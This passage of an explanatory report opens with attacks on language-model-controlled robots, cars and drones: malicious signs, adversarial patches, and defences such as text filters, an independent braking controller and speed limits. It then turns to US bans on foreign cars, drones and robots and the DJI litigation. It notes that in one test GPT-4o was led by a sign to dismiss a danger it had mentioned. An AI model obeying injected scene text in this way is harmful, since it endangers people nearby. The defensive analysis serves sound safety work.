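| Situations that attacks had caused | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

The last row is the team's own method, which they acknowledge did no better than simply pasting patches into old recordings. Both methods barely affected performance without a patch. The test covers only situations the robot could have recovered from if the patch had vanished, so the rates across all attacks would be lower. The new patches also came from the same attack method, so they are a weaker test than a patch computed to defeat the retrained model.

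The obvious defence against malicious signs is to filter out text before the model sees it. Burbano and colleagues discuss this but did not measure how well it works. They object that a robot unable to read loses much of what makes these models useful, and mention that driverless cars already have trouble with road workers who direct traffic. A filter can also hide genuine signs, as happened with one that Ma and colleagues tried.

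Authentication is more practical in a home than on a public street. A household robot could accept commands only from the people who live there, although a recorded or imitated voice might get past a weak check. On a public street, nobody can list the authorized people in advance, because a stranger may have a good reason to stop a car.

A car could instead slow or stop when text in the scene calls for more caution, but never let text overrule a detected obstacle. An attacker could still stop the car with a sign, but people can already stop it by standing in the road. This rule would have to run outside the language model, since GPT-4o's answer in the robot car test both mentioned the danger and dismissed it.

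A separate safety controller can apply the rule without reading any text. If a distance sensor detects an object within the car's stopping distance, the controller brakes, whatever the model has decided. This would probably have made the sign ineffective in the robot car test. It would not help a drone that follows the wrong car, because that flight is physically safe. None of these studies measured how much such a controller reduces the harm, which is a serious gap because an engineer would try this protection first.

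Limits on speed and force work in a similar way. Cutting an arm's top speed from 1 metre per second to 0.25 reduces its kinetic energy by a factor of 16. Two seconds of bad commands can then move the hand at most 50 centimetres instead of 2 metres, which should make it easier to recover. The drawback is that the arm works more slowly all day. Force limits protect people well from a blunt gripper but poorly from a sharp tool. A push of 50 newtons through a square centimetre of rubber is uncomfortable, but the same push through a knife tip of a tenth of a square millimetre produces a thousand times the pressure. A robot that may pick up knives therefore needs a rule about what it holds as well as how hard it pushes.

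### From research models to products

None of the attacks with signs, patches or harmful instructions described here was tested on a robot or car running the language model its maker supplied. The arms in the patch experiments were commercial products, but the researchers installed the models themselves. The driving and tracking systems in *CHAI* came from published research. Burbano and colleagues used off-the-shelf models partly because, they write, several commercial controllers let people fly drones with such models. That makes the drone tests more realistic, but it doesn't show that many owners fly their drones this way.

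Outsiders can't easily tell which machines are exposed. In a humanoid with a chatbot, such as Unitree's G1, the chatbot's language model doesn't necessarily control the legs, and in a car that answers spoken questions, the software that does so may be entirely separate from the steering. Makers could say whether words in a camera image can affect movement, and what can override them. Otherwise, a buyer has to test the machine to find out.

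Such a test would be cheap, since the traffic-sign researchers ran theirs with four borrowed or rented cars. Signs with readable words may transfer to other models better than the computed patterns in that study, because any model that can read text can read them. But the same words can fail in the wrong colours, even on the model they were written for.

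## Bans on foreign drones and connected cars

The maker of a car, drone or robot can control it without breaking in, because the maker writes the software, holds the key that signs updates and often runs the servers that the machine contacts. Governments fear that a foreign maker could use this access to collect what the sensors record or to stop its machines in a crisis, perhaps on its own government's orders. The United States has responded by barring Chinese and Russian software from the systems that drive new cars or connect them to the outside world, and by refusing approval to most new foreign-made drones and mobile robots. The US government has published little evidence that any maker has misused its access.

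### What a maker can do without hacking

A maker can collect data without attracting much attention, because cars and drones already send some to the maker for maintenance, maps or training new models. An owner can measure how much data leaves the machine but usually can't read it, because the machine encrypts it. Half an hour of drone video at 100 megabits per second adds up to 22.5 gigabytes, which an owner who measured the traffic would notice. A record of where the drone flew in that time, at 20 bytes per second, adds up to 36 kilobytes, less than a photograph. Yet such records from thousands of drones could show which bases, bridges and power stations their owners inspect, and how often.

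A maker can change how its machines behave by issuing an update, which they install because it carries the maker's genuine signature. The new version could work normally until a set date, or until a message arrives from the maker's servers, and then prevent the machine from starting. A state that can give the maker orders has the same power over every connected machine of that make, without having to find a security flaw in any of them.

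The maker can also do harm by withdrawing a service. Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan apparently stopped because they had lost contact with the company's cloud, and a maker might be able to stop its vehicles the same way by shutting down its servers on purpose. If the maker only stops issuing updates, the machines still run, but nobody repairs the flaws that researchers and criminals keep finding.

### The American rule on connected cars

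The US Department of Commerce issued its rule on connected cars in January 2025, and it took effect on 17 March. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), which contains the rule and the reasons for it, warns that China or Russia could extract sensitive data from cars or manipulate them remotely.

The bureau bases its argument more on law than on incidents. It says both countries can compel companies under their jurisdiction, including carmakers and their suppliers, to cooperate with security and intelligence services. It also says China has placed malware in American infrastructure networks for later use. This is evidence of what the Chinese state is willing to do, but it doesn't show that any carmaker has taken part in such activity.

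The Bureau of Industry and Security first considered regulating six systems. Most commenters wanted a shorter list, and the bureau settled on two. It dropped operating systems, battery management and driver assistance as separate categories. The vehicle connectivity system is the hardware and software through which a car communicates with the outside at frequencies above 450 megahertz. That includes mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, but excludes most key fobs and tyre-pressure sensors, which transmit at lower frequencies. The automated driving system drives the car without a person, and the final rule covers only its software.

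Under this rule, a Chinese LiDAR can stay in an American robotaxi. A LiDAR records the street in detail, but the recording has to leave the car through the connectivity system, and the driving software determines how the car responds to it. By regulating those two systems, the bureau covers both the main route for data to leave the car and the software that drives it, without having to inspect every sensor. The rule does not protect against a fault hidden in the sensor itself, such as one that makes it miss objects after a certain date.

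The rule applies to suppliers under the ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction of China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or Russia, wherever their factories are. A carmaker under Chinese control can't sell connected cars in the United States even if it buys the radio and the software elsewhere. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*, these carmakers also can't offer commercial self-driving services, which the bureau expects to include robotaxis.

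According to JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*, the software ban starts with model year 2027 and the connectivity hardware ban with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for hardware that doesn't belong to a model year. Carmakers usually start selling a model year during the previous calendar year, so the software ban had begun to affect cars in showrooms by late 2026. Chinese connectivity hardware could stay in new cars through model year 2029. The rule covers only passenger vehicles, though the bureau planned a separate one for commercial vehicles.

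To enforce the rule, the bureau relies largely on what companies know about their suppliers. Importers and carmakers must declare each year that they comply. The bureau had also proposed requiring lists of components and of the outside servers that the hardware contacts, but it reduced the required information after the industry commented. An inspector could have compared a list of servers with the traffic leaving a real car.

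### Foreign drones on the Covered List

Drones contain radios, so a new model generally needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The FCC can't approve equipment on its Covered List, which names products that officials have judged an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) explains that Congress or designated security agencies make this judgement, and that the FCC must then add the product without weighing the evidence again.

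In its defence budget law for 2025, Congress told a security agency to decide by 23 December 2025 whether to list two Chinese drone makers, Autel and the world leader, DJI. On 21 December, an interagency body convened by the White House judged that all foreign-made drones and their critical components posed an unacceptable risk. The law firm Wiley's note *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) describes this body as unnamed. The next day, the FCC added the drones and components to its list, along with all communications and video surveillance equipment from DJI and Autel.

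PetaPixel's *The FCC Is Weighing a Retroactive Ban on DJI Drones* (2026) describes DJI's listing as automatic, because an audit that Congress had ordered never took place. The FCC instead describes a deliberate judgement that names the equipment in the 2025 law. Most important for security, neither account mentions a technical examination of a DJI drone. The passages the FCC quotes describe what foreign drones "could" do, including surveillance, data theft and attacks.

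Mondaq's *The FCC's Covered List* lists radios, flight controllers, navigation systems, cameras, software, batteries and motors among the critical components. A flight controller can act against the pilot's commands, and a camera can record a military base. A plain motor can do neither, but it can fail, or the country that makes it can stop exporting it.

The listing blocks only new models. Shops can still import and sell previously approved models, and owners can still fly them (FCC, 2025). The FCC has also issued waivers that let makers keep sending software updates to these models. The government worries about this update channel, but closing it would leave known flaws unrepaired, which may well be worse.

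Approved models may not stay on sale for long. Even a minor change to the equipment often requires new approval (Holland & Knight, 2025), so a maker that loses the supplier of one chip may have to retire the whole model. In October 2025 the FCC also gave itself the power to stop sales of equipment it had already approved, and in the summer of 2026 it made two proposals to use that power.

One proposal would ban companies that sell DJI products under other brands. Engadget's *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* names nine companies that the FCC suspects of selling DJI products in new casings. If the suspicion is correct, buyers who avoided DJI may have bought its drones anyway, and an agency that identifies products by brand name has to keep finding new brands.

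The other proposal would stop sales of "military-grade" foreign drones, a category that includes drones with thermal cameras or LiDAR, crop sprayers, drones over 55 pounds (25 kg) and all docking stations. DJI objects that these are civilian tools, and PetaPixel points out that search and rescue teams use thermal cameras and that DJI's drones use LiDAR to avoid obstacles. Some of the categories fit the danger better than others. A docking station lets a drone take off with nobody present, so a malicious command could launch it. A 25 kg drone hits with about 35 times the energy of a 0.7 kg camera drone at the same speed. The reason for banning sales of a farm drone because it uses LiDAR to avoid trees is less clear.

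The FCC received more than 3,800 comments on this proposal, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026). Almost all opposed it, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*, and even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, didn't fully endorse the plan. People who write to a regulator tend to be those who stand to lose something, so the percentage is weak evidence of public opinion. Skydio's reluctance is more informative, because the company would gain customers under the plan.

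### Robots, vacuums and lawn mowers

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, a device counts if it moves on the ground at a distance from its operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any docking station, and has a sensor that detects its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception or data collection. This definition covers Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* notes that it also covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers.

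Industrial arms fixed in one place and vehicles of any weight are exempt. Exempting vehicles leaves a gap because the car rule covers only passenger vehicles. A driverless lorry from China could do far more damage than a robot vacuum, but neither measure would cover it unless the Department of Commerce completes its separate rule.

| Measure | What it covers | Whose products | Older products |
|---|---|---|---|
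| Car rule, January 2025 | Connectivity hardware and software, and automated-driving software | Companies under Chinese or Russian control | Earlier model years unaffected |
| Drone listing, December 2025 | Whole drones and critical components, including motors | Any foreign producer, plus DJI and Autel equipment wherever they make it | Approved models still on sale, with proposals to stop some |
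| Robot listing, July 2026 | Mobile ground robots with sensors and a network connection | Any robot made abroad or with too few American parts | Approved models still on sale |

A robot counts as American only if it is made in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The cost of a robot's parts is a poor guide to who controls it. Suppose a robot is built in the United States from parts that cost $10,000. If $4,000 of that is for foreign motors and gearboxes, the robot counts as foreign even if its computer, radio and software are American. But if its only foreign part is a $300 radio module that receives all its updates, the robot passes because American parts make up 97% of the cost.

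The FCC has closed part of this gap. Since 13 October 2026, it has refused to approve devices that contain chips or other digital hardware from a company named on the Covered List, if it would have refused the same device from that company. But according to Mondaq, a company isn't "named" just because it makes drones or robots abroad, so an approved robot could still contain a radio from a Chinese company that isn't named on the list.

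### DJI's challenge

DJI asked the FCC on 21 January 2026 to reconsider its listing. On 20 February, it also asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the decision. In its *Petition for Review* (2026), DJI argues that the FCC exceeded its legal authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process.

The FCC asked the court on 6 March to dismiss the case without considering any of this. It argued that its decision wasn't final while DJI's request for reconsideration was pending. It also argued that because staff had made the decision, DJI had to appeal to the commissioners before going to court. DJI replied on 15 April with its *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

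*FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*, another note by Wiley, explains that the FCC has no set deadline for ruling on an appeal against its staff. A listing takes effect at once, so a company can lose market access and then wait indefinitely for the ruling that would let it sue.

The FCC had apparently still not decided on the request in November. On 17 November, Cole (2026) reported in *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban* that the Defense Department opposed DJI's and Autel's requests. The Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled on the motion to dismiss by then.

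DJI has done somewhat better in a separate case over its inclusion on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military. On 14 August the appeals court in Washington ordered a lower court to reconsider the case. *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the judges as finding "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's view that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. But DJI remains on the list while a judge examines classified evidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. The ruling doesn't settle whether DJI's drones are safe to use.

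A third case may decide how far the FCC can restrict models it has approved. In October the Chinese camera maker Hikvision argued before the same Washington court that the FCC can't withdraw approvals. *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the judges didn't seem persuaded. If Hikvision loses, the FCC will have a stronger case for taking approved drones off sale.

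### Access is easier to prove than misuse

Makers have access to many of these machines, because any company that sends updates over a network can change its products after selling them. Researchers found that Unitree had an undocumented tunnel into its customers' networks, but they didn't show that the company had ever used it to watch anybody.

The officials who put robots on the Covered List cited an incident in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. Judging by the number, the incident seems to involve the flaw that a customer found in DJI's Romo vacuums. If so, the cause was the maker's carelessness, not misuse.

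A maker or its government could misuse its access to cars and drones, for example by sending an update that stops cars during a diplomatic crisis or by giving drone footage of a base to a foreign intelligence service. The public parts of the American decisions describe no such case. Classified evidence may exist, and governments have good reasons to protect their sources, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they haven't seen. The lack of public cases isn't very reassuring either, because a state would keep such access hidden until it needed it.

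DJI has tried to answer suspicion of its drones with a security test. In June 2026 it announced that the American firm OnDefend had spent five months attacking two of its drones, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, and their controllers. The testers examined the software, hardware and radio links, and reported no flaws of medium severity or above. DJI gave the assessment to the FCC, whose *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology* (2026) invited public comment on it by 28 August.

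The result is useful evidence that an outsider would have trouble breaking into those two drones, but much weaker evidence about DJI itself, because no test can examine its future conduct. If a maker issues an update every month, a drone that testers received at the start of a five-month assessment is five versions out of date by the end, and each update could add a new function. Testing can also miss a function that only a rare signal activates, just as it can miss a hidden trigger word in a robot's model.

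### Acting before there is proof

Supporters of a ban can accept all this and still have a good argument. If a maker could use its access to do great harm and nobody can tell in advance whether it will, a government that waits for proof may not get it until the maker stops a fleet. By then it would be too late to buy different machines. If owners replace a fifth of their drones each year, 60% of the old ones are still in use after two years. A company's promises don't remove the danger, because its government can change the law or give a secret order, and the managers may have to obey.

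This argument is strongest for cars. Few Chinese-brand cars are on American roads, so the United States can avoid becoming dependent on them with fairly little disruption to drivers today. A car is heavy and fast, usually stays in use for more than ten years, and records wherever its owner goes.

Another reason to ban foreign drones is to protect the supply of parts, which has little to do with spying. If a country can't make its own motors and batteries, its supplier may refuse to sell them during a war, as China did with key drone parts for Ukraine. The interagency body included the strength of the American drone industry among its reasons. This explains why motors are on the list, but a government could also support its factories with subsidies or guaranteed orders.

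DJI, which has an obvious interest in the matter, calls the restrictions protectionism, and their design gives the charge some support. The drone and robot listings cover every foreign country by default, including allies, and makers must seek exemptions. That is hard to explain if the danger is that China can compel its companies. The Pentagon exempted certain drones and components early in 2026, according to Goodwin Procter's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination*. Makers can also ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security to clear a particular drone. The car rule needs no such exemptions for allied makers, because it has been based from the start on who controls the supplier.

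The restrictions first hurt people who depend on the products. Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* reports that Chinese companies made nearly 90% of the humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, and that founders of American robot start-ups consider the 65% threshold nearly impossible to meet at present. Some motors and sensors aren't available from American suppliers, and employees have reportedly flown parts over from China in their luggage to keep prototypes working. Two American makers, Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics, welcome the protection from cheaper competitors. The rule is meant to reduce dependence on China, but in the short run it may slow down some of the companies that are supposed to replace Chinese suppliers.

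A ban also doesn't fix ordinary security flaws. The Vision 60 robot and Shark's vacuums, both American brands, had serious flaws too, and a Chinese intelligence officer could exploit flaws like those without the maker's help. Bans alone reduce the danger from suppliers but leave a government exposed to other attackers.

The car rule is better designed than the drone listing. It targets the components a supplier could use to do harm and the countries that might order a supplier to do so, and it gives companies years to comply. The drone listing is so broad that it treats a Swiss motor and a Chinese flight controller as the same kind of risk until someone grants an exemption.

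### Measures short of a ban

China has the same worry about American cars but has mostly used narrower limits. In 2021, according to press reports, its armed forces barred Teslas from military compounds because of the cars' cameras, while Tesla continued to make and sell cars in Shanghai. Rules that took effect that October require companies to store important vehicle data, including data about military areas, in China and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. In 2024 a Chinese industry association listed Tesla's Shanghai-built models among cars that met data-security requirements, and Tesla said that local authorities had lifted restrictions on its cars.

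Limits on where a car may go are inexpensive and easy to understand, and they protect the most important places, but not a general's home address or the road outside a military base. Storing a car's data in the country where it was recorded makes it harder for a foreign government to demand the data, but easier for the local government. It also doesn't prevent software updates from abroad, so a car that stores its recordings in Shanghai can still receive new software from California.

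An operator with technical staff can take control of updates, for example by having machines install new software only if both the maker and the operator have signed it. The maker then can't change the fleet alone, and an intruder who steals the operator's key can't install their own software. Before signing, the operator can try the update on a few machines or wait for an independent laboratory to examine it. The laboratory publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the version it examined, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The operator then checks that the update has the same fingerprint. This keeps the audit up to date as long as somebody pays for a new examination of each update.

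If the operator tests each update for two weeks before installing it, attackers have those two weeks to exploit any known flaw that the update fixes, across the whole fleet. The test would also miss a malicious function set to start after a month. The laboratory would be more likely to find such a function in the source code, but makers are reluctant to hand that over, and the laboratory would also have to confirm that the update was built from it. Few households could do any of this, so the owner of a robot vacuum or a family car can realistically only trust the maker or buy from another one.

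Some machines can work without a connection. A drone that inspects a dam can store its pictures on a memory card, and a technician can check updates and install them by hand. The maker then can't reach the drone in flight unless it has hidden a radio or a dormant function in the hardware. A robotaxi can't work like this for long, because it needs ride orders, fresh maps and sometimes remote advice. The operator can still put its own gateway between the car and the network, so the car contacts only approved servers. If one of those servers belongs to the maker, the operator has to decide which messages to let through, but it can't read those the maker encrypts.
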